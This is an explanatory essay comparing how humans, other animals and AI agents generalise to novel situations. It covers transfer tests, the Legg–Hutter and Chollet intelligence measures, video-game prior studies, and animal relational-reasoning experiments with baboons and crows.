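# Generalisation to novel situations in humans, other animals and AI agents

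## What the claim says and why it is made

Generalisation means using what one has learned or inherited to do well in situations that differ from those that experience or evolution prepared one for. A child who can open one kind of jar generalises a little by opening another kind, while an engineer who designs the first vehicle to land on Mars generalises a great deal. Psychologists and biologists have long compared how far humans and other animals can generalise, and computer scientists now ask the same about artificial intelligence (AI). A common view is that humans can cope with situations that nothing prepared them for and foresee the results of their actions far ahead, while other animals can do only what instinct or training equips them to do.

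The entry on *general intelligence* in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, illustrates this view by comparing builders. Bees build hives and beavers build dams without first studying engineering, while a person can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb of reinforcement inside it. Nineteenth-century writers already often used bees and beavers as examples when they disputed whether instinct or intelligence guided animal builders, according to the magazine Cabinet. The question mattered to them because it bore on what separates animals from people.

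Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, make the same point using animal movement. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that a peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea. Neither animal would survive the other's dive. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in metal vehicles they designed themselves. Soares and Yudkowsky credit the versatility of human minds, since humans have no special instinct for either activity.

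Both examples rest on an argument from evolution. Natural selection can build a particular skill into a species only if the skill affected its ancestors' survival or reproduction. Human ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so human genes cannot carry knowledge of skyscrapers or moon rockets. People have to learn such things, and the range of what they can learn needs explaining. The LessWrong entry proposes that tasks which look unrelated require some of the same mental work. Sailing a ship and forging a sword, for instance, both require a person to control movements and correct errors in real time. If human brains do that shared work better than chimpanzee brains, humans will be better at both crafts, and at many others, without a separate instinct for each. The entry calls this example hugely oversimplified, and it leaves open which abilities make up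 the human advantage.

Breadth and foresight tend to appear together in such arguments because, outside a board game, seeing far ahead usually means following causes from one domain into another. The same entry illustrates this with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo chose its moves by working out where they could lead, but its search covered only legal moves on the board. An unscrupulous opponent with wider knowledge could also telephone Lee in the middle of the night so that he would play badly the next day. To find that plan, the opponent would need to know enough about phones and people to predict that the call would make Lee's phone ring, that the ringing would wake him, and that broken sleep would leave him tired and more likely to make mistakes.

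The falcon example cannot by itself show, though, that one human mind is more versatile than one falcon's or one chimpanzee's. People outfly falcons only in aircraft, which depend on the work of thousands of others and on knowledge that societies have stored and added to over generations. No one person could work out the aerodynamics, smelt the alloy and refine the fuel in a lifetime. Individuals who are far better than apes at solving new problems could eventually produce an aircraft, but so could individuals who are only somewhat better at that and very much better at learning from each other.

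### Degree or kind

People who agree that the gap is large have disagreed for centuries about what kind of gap it is. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes held that animals have no reason at all. He wrote that reason is "an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion", whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He concluded that no animal or machine could have enough separate arrangements to act well in all the circumstances of life. He did not accept superior skill at one task as evidence of reason, because a clock measures time more exactly than a person does but cannot think.

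Charles Darwin took the opposite side in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He granted that the difference between human and animal minds is immense, and imagined an ape that could plan a raid on a garden or crack nuts with a stone, but would admit that the thought of shaping a stone into a tool was beyond it. He nevertheless called the difference "certainly one of degree and not of kind", because he found the beginnings of memory, attention, curiosity and reason in other animals.

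Both positions have modern defenders. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, for example, argue for a difference in kind in *Darwin's mistake* (2008). But the two positions are closer than they sound. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), the psychologists Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that an increase in how much information a brain can process may be enough to produce abilities that differ in kind. Their theory predicts that other species will have at least partial success on every ability thought to be uniquely human, and will fall further behind as a task demands more memory or attention. If the difference were one of kind in the older sense, animals should fail some problems however much the experimenter simplified them.

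### Five premises

The common view combines several statements that could be true or false separately. Adding the recent question about AI gives five:

1. Humans do well in many kinds of situation for which neither evolution nor training prepared them.
2. Other animals do well only in situations close to those that evolution or training prepared them for.
3. Humans foresee the results of their actions over long horizons, and other animals only over short or fixed ones.
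4. The difference lies in individual minds, and not only in what people pass on to each other.
5. AI agents, meaning AI systems that act in steps towards a goal, now match or exceed humans in the breadth that premise 1 describes or the foresight that premise 3 describes, in some domains.

If a crow solved problems very unlike anything in its past, premise 2 would be false, but premise 1 could still be true. If human superiority turned out to come entirely from teaching and techniques passed down from earlier generations, premise 4 would be false, though premise 1 might still be true of adults who have had that teaching. The statement about AI does not depend on the statements about animals.

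### What would count as evidence about humans and other animals

Everyday accomplishments are poor evidence for premise 1. Driving is too recent for humans to have evolved for it, but learners take lessons, and manufacturers design cars around human hands, eyes and reaction times. A better test is to put people in an invented environment without instructions and count how many actions they need to learn how it works. Quick success in many very different environments of this kind would support the premise. Success only after long trial and error, or only among people trained on similar puzzles, would count against it.

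With animals, the main difficulty is telling how they succeeded. Associative learning means learning which cues and actions bring reward, without a model of why they do. It can produce behaviour that looks like insight. In the trap task, which Visalberghi and Limongelli published in 1994, an animal has to get food out of a tube or box with a hole in the middle and a trap beneath the hole. If the animal pushes the food in the wrong direction, it drops into the trap. An animal that succeeds may understand that objects fall through holes, or it may equally have learned, over many rewarded trials, to push food away from anything that looks like the trap.

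To separate these possibilities, researchers use a transfer test, in which a second task keeps the rule of the first but looks different, so that the old cues no longer lead to the reward. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, a review of research on humans and other animals, describe a version in which the experimenter moves the trap to a new position, where it may still block the food or may instead act as a bridge that supports it. An animal that has only learned to avoid anything that looks like the trap will also avoid the bridge, while one that follows what the object does to the food can treat it as an obstacle in one position and a help in the other.

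If premise 2 is true, other animals should fail tests of this sort, or pass them only when the problem resembles something they do in their natural lives. Repeated success on transfer tests far from anything the species does in the wild would refute the premise. Failures are harder to interpret because, as Laland and Seed point out, a difference in performance may come from the ability under study or from weaker working memory, poorer eyesight, clumsier limbs or lack of interest in the reward. An experimenter who wants to conclude that chimpanzees do not understand support has to rule out the other causes first.

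Evidence of foresight can mislead in a similar way. A young squirrel buries nuts in autumn before it has ever lived through a winter. The nuts will feed it months later, but the squirrel need not imagine winter to bury them, and the same instinct does not help it prepare for anything else. Foresight in the stricter sense means acting now on a representation of a future situation that differs from the present one. An animal would show it by preparing for a need it does not yet feel, in a setting where neither instinct nor past reward for the same act explains the preparation.

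One can measure how far such foresight reaches by the delay before the result arrives, the number of steps in the plan, or the number of alternative outcomes the planner keeps in mind. An ape might take a single action for a result that comes much later and still be unable to plan four actions in a row. Premise 3 would gain support if humans exceeded other animals on all of these measures, and it would need narrowing if they did so on only one. For humans, the accuracy of the plans also needs testing. People plan thirty years ahead, but such a plan shows foresight only to the extent that its author correctly predicts the results of the actions.

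The cleanest test of premise 4 is an experiment nobody would be allowed to run. Penn and colleagues quote a thought experiment by the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy, in which a child born on a desert island survives alone to adulthood. Tomasello and Rakoczy expected this person's cognitive skills to differ only a little from those of other great apes. If they are right, premise 4 is nearly false. Penn and colleagues think the cognitive gap goes much deeper than language or culture can explain, so they would expect the islander to reason in ways no other ape does.

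Researchers have to use substitutes. They can compare apes with children too young to have absorbed much teaching, or apes raised by people with apes raised by other apes. They can also give adults problems that inherited knowledge doesn't help solve. If humans still had an advantage in all these tests, that would support premise 4. An advantage that shrank as the teaching shrank would instead favour the view of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), traces human brilliance to the sharing of information across communities and generations.

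In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2026) separate the possible causes by distinguishing what evolution has built into a species, such as the nest-building of ants and bees, from what an individual works out and what a group achieves by cooperating. They suspect that people overrate their individual intelligence because each person draws on a "community of knowledge" whose contents they mostly do not know. If so, intuition is a bad guide to premise 4 and probably makes it seem more plausible than it is.

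### What would count as evidence about AI agents

Most current AI agents are built around a language model, a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Pothos and Widdows trace the idea to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in the 1940s approximated English from the statistics of letter and word sequences, sampling by hand from random pages of books. Modern models replace Shannon's counts with a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units until the network predicts an enormous body of text well. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

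A language model alone turns an input into an output. An AI agent uses a language model to choose an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next action, until it reaches its goal or gives up. For example, an agent that repairs software may run a program, read the error message, change a line and run the program again. The software around the model, called the harness, determines what information the model receives, what it can carry over from one step to the next and which tools it can use. People usually write the harness, which complicates any test of premise 5. If an agent masters an unfamiliar game only after an engineer has added advice about such games to the harness, the engineer did part of the generalising.

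Researchers usually measure AI systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Pothos and Widdows identify a forerunner in the Cranfield experiments on indexing documents, which established the practice of scoring search systems on held-out data, meaning data not used to build the system. Holding data back serves roughly the same purpose for machines as a transfer test does for animals, since it guards against a system that has merely stored the answers. It is hard to keep test data separate for language models because their training text includes much of the web, where benchmark questions appear alongside their solutions.

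High skill in one activity would not establish premise 5. Soares and Yudkowsky mention Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not even play checkers. Descartes would have classed it with the clock, as a machine that does one thing well. He also expected that no machine would ever reply sensibly to whatever people said in its presence. Chatbots now do so routinely, and the remaining question from his argument is whether machines can act well in many different circumstances.

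If agents learned many unfamiliar environments in about as few actions as people need, that would support the premise on breadth. To support it on foresight, they would have to complete long chains of dependent steps, or predict events, as reliably as skilled people do. It would count against the premise if scores collapsed when a researcher changed a task's appearance but kept its rules, or if they depended on a harness tailored to the test. Choosing fair tasks is harder, because a task that is new to one kind of mind may be familiar to another. A model may have processed more puzzles in training than any person could read in a lifetime, but lack the practice with solid objects that every toddler has. Researchers who want a task that is new to both models and people usually have to invent it and keep it secret until the test.

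## What makes a mind general and a situation new

The claim that people cope with situations nothing prepared them for depends on how we define generality and novelty. A mind's generality is the breadth of situations across which it can generalise. A situation is novel to a mind if neither the mind's own history nor the process that made the mind has prepared it for that situation. That process is evolution for an animal and design and training for a machine. Both generality and novelty come in degrees, and researchers disagree about how to measure them.

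### Generality, skill and speed of learning

In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky explain generality with an example of two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises a separate sequence of turns for each place she needs to reach, such as the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map until she knows the town's layout. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, because Beth has to plan each trip, but Alice is in trouble when she has to drive somewhere new without directions. Beth can find her way there, and can also work out how to avoid rush-hour traffic.

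Alice could try to catch up by memorising more routes. In a town with fifty destinations, she would need 1,225 to drive between any two of them. She might then know more about the town than Beth, but a single closed street could still leave her lost. Soares and Yudkowsky therefore advise asking how much a mind can learn rather than how much it knows. An observer who followed both drivers on an ordinary weekday would see no difference between them until someone closed Third Street. An experimenter who gives an animal a transfer test is doing much the same thing as closing the street.

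Skill is a poor guide to generality too. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Chollet (2019) points out that nobody is born knowing chess. A person who plays it well must have learned to, and anyone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. The same inference fails for a machine, because its developers can produce skill without general ability, either by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by training it on almost unlimited examples. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. Within days after it was opened to the public, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

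A mind can also learn quickly without being general. In a review of animal testing in *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses. A rat that learns a rule about odours in a few trials may be slow to learn the same rule about shapes.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo draws a related distinction between two kinds of AI. A task-based system does well at many tasks only because its developers optimised it for each of them. A generalisation-based system can take on a new task with little or no training for it, by drawing on its experience of other tasks. Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, which can power almost anything, though somebody has to design each appliance. His example of the generalisation-based approach was GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that did well on many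 language tasks without specific training for them. Humans also generalise in this way, since evolution and childhood train them on tasks very different from adults' paid work.

Ngo treats the distinction as a spectrum, because the boundaries between tasks are partly arbitrary. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero trained by playing against itself and then played humans, whose styles of play differ from its own. Playing itself and playing humans could count as one task or two, but they are similar either way. Running a company is near the other end of the spectrum. Every decision depends on the firm's industry, culture and competitors, and there are too few chief executives to supply the training data that a task-based system would need.

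In the podcast episode *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo says that some people understand general intelligence as success in a wide range of environments, some as the ability to pick up a task from a couple of demonstrations, and some as coherent action over days or months. He thinks these abilities go together, because memorised rules are enough for a narrow task but fail when the environments are varied, the data scarce or the time long. They may often go together, but the fast-learning rat lacks the other two, so evidence of quick learning or long planning is not enough to show breadth.

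### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter tried to express breadth as a single number that would apply equally to a human, a fly or a chatbot. In their framework, an agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and sends back actions. An environment can be anything whose behaviour a computer program can describe, including games of chance. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1, so the total an agent can expect to collect there, called V, lies between 0 and 1.

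There are infinitely many such environments, so one cannot simply average over them with equal weights. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight than complex ones. They measure complexity by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a long irregular string usually has no description much shorter than itself. An agent's universal intelligence, for which they use the Greek letter upsilon, is then

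Υ = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × V

where the sum runs over all environments. Each additional bit of K halves an environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, and intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but it gives 58 when k is 5. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that favour simple explanations to do well on average, even though those explanations are sometimes wrong.

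On this measure the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low. It can only play chess, and if the shortest program for the game of chess were only 100 bits long, perfect play would add less than 10⁻³⁰ to its score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that records its observations, actions and rewards in a table and usually repeats whatever earned the most reward. This learner would lose every game of chess against Deep Blue, but it can pick up simple regularities in a huge number of environments.

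Breadth in this sense also requires some foresight. Legg and Hutter describe an environment modelled on a playground slide, where an agent earns a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for sliding down. An agent that considers only its next reward will rest forever, apart from the occasional random climb. An agent that adds up its next two rewards will climb, so it scores higher here and in every other environment where giving up an early reward leads to a larger one later.

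An invented example shows how the formula weighs breadth against excellence, and where it is weak. Suppose only three environments exist. A specialist collects the full reward in environment A and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist collects 0.6 in all three. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, because an operation built into one language may take several lines in another. The table therefore gives K in two programming languages, X and Y.

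| Environment | K in X | Weight in X | K in Y | Weight in Y | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores 0.5 with either language. The generalist scores 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 0.525 with language X, but only 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.125 + 0.0625) = 0.4125 with language Y. Neither agent has changed, but their ranking reverses because the descriptions of B and C are each one bit longer in language Y.

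Legg and Hutter acknowledge this problem and concede that nobody has found an elegant way to single out the right language. However, a change of language can alter K by at most roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages, and they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the languages are simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. Without it, it is hard to see why one set of weights should be better than another.

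Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can find K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test from the score, which one can only approach through ever longer computation. In the 2007 paper, Legg and Hutter say they do not know how well a person would do. They suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

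### Chollet's measure

Universal intelligence depends on what an agent achieves, whatever it cost to get there. Chollet thinks the cost is essential. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the test cases departed from the practice cases. Leaving out some averaging, each task contributes

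value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to the score. Value is how much the tester cares about the task. Priors are the knowledge and assumptions that a system has before it begins. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, and one of them needed half as much prior knowledge and experience, it scores twice as high.

Chollet defines the quantities in this ratio with the same kind of program length that Legg and Hutter use. If the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long and the system's initial state already supplies 200 of them, the system's priors for that task are 0.2. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly counts. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives at each step of its training. If a system has learned enough after ten of a hundred steps, the other ninety, which repeat the lesson, do not count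 towards its experience, while all hundred count for a slower system that needs them.

Generalisation difficulty measures how much of the solution would still be missing given the system's initial state and the shortest program that handles all the practice cases. Chollet illustrates the idea with labelled points on a line. During practice, the learner sees that the point −0.75 is false and the point 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fit these points is "true if greater than zero". This rule fails on the test point −0.1, whose correct label is true. A longer program that stores both practice points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

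Chollet notes that this is in tension with Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter recommend choosing the simplest hypothesis when several are consistent with the evidence. Chollet worries that the shortest way of handling past situations discards information that may matter later. He compares this to a child who by the age of ten has learned only the behaviour that obtains the most sweets.

Chollet's ratio depends on the same program lengths, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a person or an ape. He offers it as a guide for designing tests, not as the one true definition. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Averaging can also hide the difference between efficiency and breadth. Chollet insists that testers state the range of tasks, because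 otherwise a high score over a narrow range looks the same as one over a wide range.

He built a test on this basis, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Its puzzles require only the knowledge that many developmental psychologists think infants have from birth: that the world contains solid, lasting objects, that some of these pursue goals, and that things have number and position. They involve no language or school knowledge. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, applies the same idea to AI agents in unfamiliar games.

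### New to whom?

Chollet also grades generalisation by how much novelty a system can handle. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible game does not generalise at all, because no position is new to it. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar kind, as when a program trained on photographs of cats and dogs sorts new ones. Broad generalisation means handling a whole family of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers did not foresee. A robot would show it by making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet credited only humans, and possibly some other intelligent species, with extreme generalisation. He relates it to the *g* factor, the common factor in people's scores on different mental tests.

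Much machine-learning research has used "generalisation" to mean only the local grade. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) separates three meanings of the word. Generalisation can be a process (forming a general idea from particular cases), a product (the resulting concept or rule) or an operator (applying that product to new cases). Cognitive scientists usually mean the forming of concepts. In statistical AI, a model generalises if it makes accurate predictions on new data. The classical theory assumes that the new data resemble the training data, and it offers no general guarantee when they do not.

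The two fields can therefore disagree about the same result. Ilievski and colleagues mention a program that might learn to tell oranges from avocados by colour alone. It would do very well on new photographs of ripe fruit, so an engineer could report that it generalises. A psychologist who showed it a green orange would conclude that it never had the concept of an orange. The operator meaning is the most practical for comparing a crow, a child and a program, because a researcher can observe how each handles a new case but cannot look directly at the concept behind it. The new case must differ from the old ones in the right way, as a green orange does.

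Whether a situation is new also depends on who has met it before. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program, ANALOGY, that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Each puzzle could be new to the program, but Evans knew the type in advance and had worked out how to solve it. Chollet calls generalisation "system-centric" if the situation is new only to the system and "developer-aware" if it is new to the developers as well. Leaked test answers can undermine even claims of system-centric generalisation. Ilievski and colleagues report that Li and Flanigan found ChatGPT did surprisingly well on every benchmark published before its release and much worse on every one published later.

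For animals, evolution plays the role that the developer plays for an AI system. A young squirrel has never lived through a winter, but its instincts evolved in ancestors that had. Chollet argues that people generalise both to situations that are new to them personally, which they adapt to quickly, and to situations that no human met during the evolution of the species.

Even then, something in the situation is usually familiar. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this familiarity matters. They designed a game in which a small figure has to climb ladders, fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Then they made versions that looked different but had the same structure, reward and shortest path to the door. They recruited a different 120 people online for each version, told them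 nothing about the goal, and asked them to finish as fast as they could with the arrow keys.

| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
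| Objects have misleading looks (an ice cream is deadly) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects are gone | 20 | 40 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random and took 20 minutes on average. That average may well understate the difficulty, because so many players gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish the game only by memorising it, as Alice would.

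To test whether the altered screens were simply more confusing to look at, Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller set of games to a program that learned by trial and error and had no knowledge of keys or ladders. Removing the objects' meanings, hiding the objects or disguising the empty space did not significantly affect the program's performance, so the human slowdown in those cases points fairly clearly to missing knowledge. The program did need nearly twice as many actions when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, which the researchers attributed to a built-in feature of its neural network. The human slowdown from that change is therefore harder to interpret.

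The same knowledge explains part of the human lead over machines in such games. On a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million. After the researchers disguised the graphics, people needed 6,500 and the program still needed about 4 million, so the human advantage fell from roughly 1,300-fold to roughly 600-fold. That is still a large advantage, but the players had kept much of their knowledge, including which way things fall and what arrow keys do. We can also infer little from this comparison about current AI agents, because they start with a great deal of knowledge from their training.

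Prior knowledge can also do harm. In another small game, a robot stood near a princess, and the researchers had hidden rewards in the empty space around them. Human players assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

These results complicate the suggestion to test human generality by putting people in an invented environment and counting their actions. An environment can have new rules and still be full of familiar-looking objects, such as doors. Quick success there would be evidence of generality, but of a kind that relies on familiar parts. Dubey and colleagues also found that the cues that mattered most were those infants can use earliest. Babies expect objects to hold together and move as wholes by about two months, and begin to group things by similarity at three to five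 months, long before they recognise individual objects quickly and accurately. Chollet believes that humans share most of this early knowledge with other primates. If he is right, this knowledge helps explain why people do so well in unfamiliar games, but it cannot by itself explain why they would do better than apes.

### Is human generality an illusion?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny that humans are general in any meaningful sense. They argue that the usual case for human generality is circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the model of it. Evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world, so walking feels easier to them than chess, though engineers have found chess much easier to automate. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess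 player ever, but it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays far better. On this view, humans are bad at chess, and Carlsen looks good only compared with other humans. People feel general because they cannot notice the many tasks they cannot do.

In a reply reported by Goldfeder and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He holds that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time, memory or attention, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their position is stronger, because even a very simple computer can compute anything computable if it has unlimited memory and time, so Hassabis's standard would not distinguish people from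 machines that nobody considers intelligent.

They also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that any two learning methods do equally well on average over every possible problem. Suppose someone has to guess the next symbol in a row of zeros and ones. For every row that continues with a one, another row is identical up to that point but continues with a zero. Over all possible rows, no method of guessing can be right more than half the time. A learner does better than chance only if it assumes something about the world and the assumption holds.

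The theorem rules out a mind that is best at everything, but few people who call humans general mean that. The LessWrong entry *general intelligence* claims only that human intelligence is significantly more widely applicable than chimpanzee intelligence. It acknowledges that people learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, and that no human is clever enough to undo a good cryptographic hash, a calculation designed to be practically impossible to reverse. These limits don't affect the comparison with chimpanzees, because they only show that humans fall short of an impossible ideal.

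Machines can be compared in the same way. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that a variant of the first algorithm to master Go later broke records in chess and did well at Atari video games. It could not have driven a car to the store, but it was plainly more general than Deep Blue.

Chollet takes a middle position by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna, and people also use them to swim across lakes and climb Mount Everest, but those bodies would be useless on Venus or in the atmosphere of Jupiter. Minds have similar limits. People easily find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than a very simple rule that always picks the farthest remaining point. They pack two-dimensional shapes well, three-dimensional shapes less well, and four-dimensional shapes hardly at all. Chollet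 concludes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call that phrase a contradiction in terms, but they propose measuring how fast a system learns new tasks, which is close to Chollet's own measure. They disagree with him mainly about the word "general" and about whether human performance should be the standard.

Their objection is stronger when applied to the choice of tests. A forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, makes the related point that people can solve many problems only when these are presented in a form that is easy for humans to understand. The disguised video games support this, since people took about eleven times as long to solve the same problem once its familiar form was gone. Someone who draws up a list of varied situations will tend to choose ones that humans can perceive and make sense of, and to leave out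 ones like finding one's way by echoes, so humans will look more general than they are. The comparative claim can still hold, but only if humans keep their lead when the problems come in a form that suits the other animal at least as well as it suits humans.

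## Whether animals carry relations and causes over to new cases

The rule "choose the pair that match" works for pebbles, playing cards or any other objects. An animal that learned this rule, rather than just which objects bring food, could apply it in situations very unlike any that it or its ancestors had faced. Causal rules are just as widely useful, since an unsupported object falls whatever it looks like. Under premise 2, other animals do well only in situations close to those that evolution or training prepared them for, so they should not be able to apply such rules to very different cases.

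### Same and different

Psychologists often test relational reasoning in animals with sameness, arguably the simplest relation. In the same-different task, an animal learns to respond one way when two items match and another way when they differ, and is then tested on new items. In relational match-to-sample, the animal sees a sample pair and has to choose between a pair of identical shapes (BB) and a pair of different shapes (CD). BB is correct if the sample shapes are identical (AA), and CD is correct if they differ (EF). The correct pair shares no shape with the sample, so the animal cannot find it by looking for a shape it has just seen.

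The psychologist David Premack reported in 1983 that only chimpanzees with language training passed these tasks. Other species have passed since. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn and colleagues report that parrots, dolphins, baboons and pigeons succeeded at the same-different task with two items. The psychologist Jennifer Vonk found that three orangutans and a gorilla could match relations between pairs without training in symbols. Baboons and pigeons have also matched relations, though with larger displays.

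Penn and colleagues accept these results but do not think they show that any animal understands sameness. They point out that a display of identical items has no variety, while a display of different items has some. An animal could therefore judge each display only by how varied it looks, ignoring the individual items and how they relate. For the same-different task, it need only learn one response to low variety and another to high variety. For relational matching, it could follow the rule "if the sample has little variety, choose the display with little variety". This procedure gives the right answer every time, so an animal could pass without doing anything more. It may not connect sameness in this task with sameness in any other.

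This reasoning shows that the tests are weak evidence for a concept of sameness, but an animal might still have the concept. Penn and colleagues argue that animals do rely on variety, citing experiments by the psychologist Edward Wasserman and his colleagues in which pigeons and baboons found the same-different task much easier with 16 items in each display than with 2. An animal with a concept of sameness should be able to apply it equally well to 2 items and to 16, but 16 different items have much more variety than 2.

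Wasserman's group measured variety by entropy, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of information:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each kind of icon's share of the display, and the sum runs over all kinds. If 16 icons are all different, each has a share of 1/16. The base-2 logarithm of 1/16 is −4, so each icon contributes 4/16 of a bit and the display has an entropy of 4 bits. Two different icons have shares of 1/2 and contribute half a bit each, for a total of 1 bit. If all icons are identical, their single kind has a share of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0 bits however many icons there are.

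An animal that compares entropies should therefore have trouble with small displays, but only when the icons differ. Joël Fagot and colleagues tested this in 2001 with two baboons and two people. All four learned relational matching with displays of 16 icons and then succeeded with new icons. When the researchers cut the sample to 2 icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons did as well as before when the 2 icons were identical, but fell to chance when they were different. With identical icons, the sample's entropy stayed at 0. With different icons, it dropped from 4 bits to 1, which is harder to tell from 0.

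The baboons still succeeded with samples of three or four icons, which have an entropy of about 1.6 or 2 bits if all the icons differ. Penn and colleagues conclude that nonhuman species differ from each other only in how finely they judge variety, and that humans alone sharply distinguish no variety from any variety at all.

The baboon experiment is good evidence about those baboons, because the entropy explanation accounts for which trials they failed as well as for the fact that they failed. It is weaker evidence about apes, because an orangutan that can match pairs already distinguishes 1 bit of entropy from 0. Its choices could come from a concept of sameness or from a finer sense of variety than the baboons had. Wasserman and his colleagues found that variety influences people's answers too, although most people still call a display different if it contains any mismatch.

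Penn and colleagues have better evidence that animals don't carry what they learn about sameness from one task to another. Dalila Bovet and Jacques Vauclair trained baboons to judge whether two objects looked the same, and separately to sort objects into food and not food. They then asked the baboons to treat two objects as the same if both were food or if neither was. The baboons needed another 14,576 trials on average before they were right 80% of the time with new pairs. They eventually learned a rule that applied to objects that looked very different, but their earlier training on sameness seems to have helped them little.

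### Crows that matched relations without training

Wasserman also worked on a study that challenged this view. Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015), in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, tested two hooded crows that had learned only to match cards with the same colour, shape or number of items. The crows then saw cards with pairs of items for the first time. In 36 of the 48 trials in each session, one of the choices physically matched the sample. In the other 12, only the relation between the items could identify the correct card. The experimenter put mealworms under both cards in these 12 trials, so the crows could not learn the rule from the rewards.

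The researchers ran the test with size, then shape, then colour. In the first sessions of these tests, the two crows together made the relational choice in 56 of 72 trials (78%), compared with about 36 expected from guessing. Over all eight sessions of each test, one crow averaged 69% and the other about 75%. Neither improved with practice, so they probably did not learn the rule during the tests. Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues later found in *Analogical reasoning in amazons* that amazon parrots also matched relations without training on that task.

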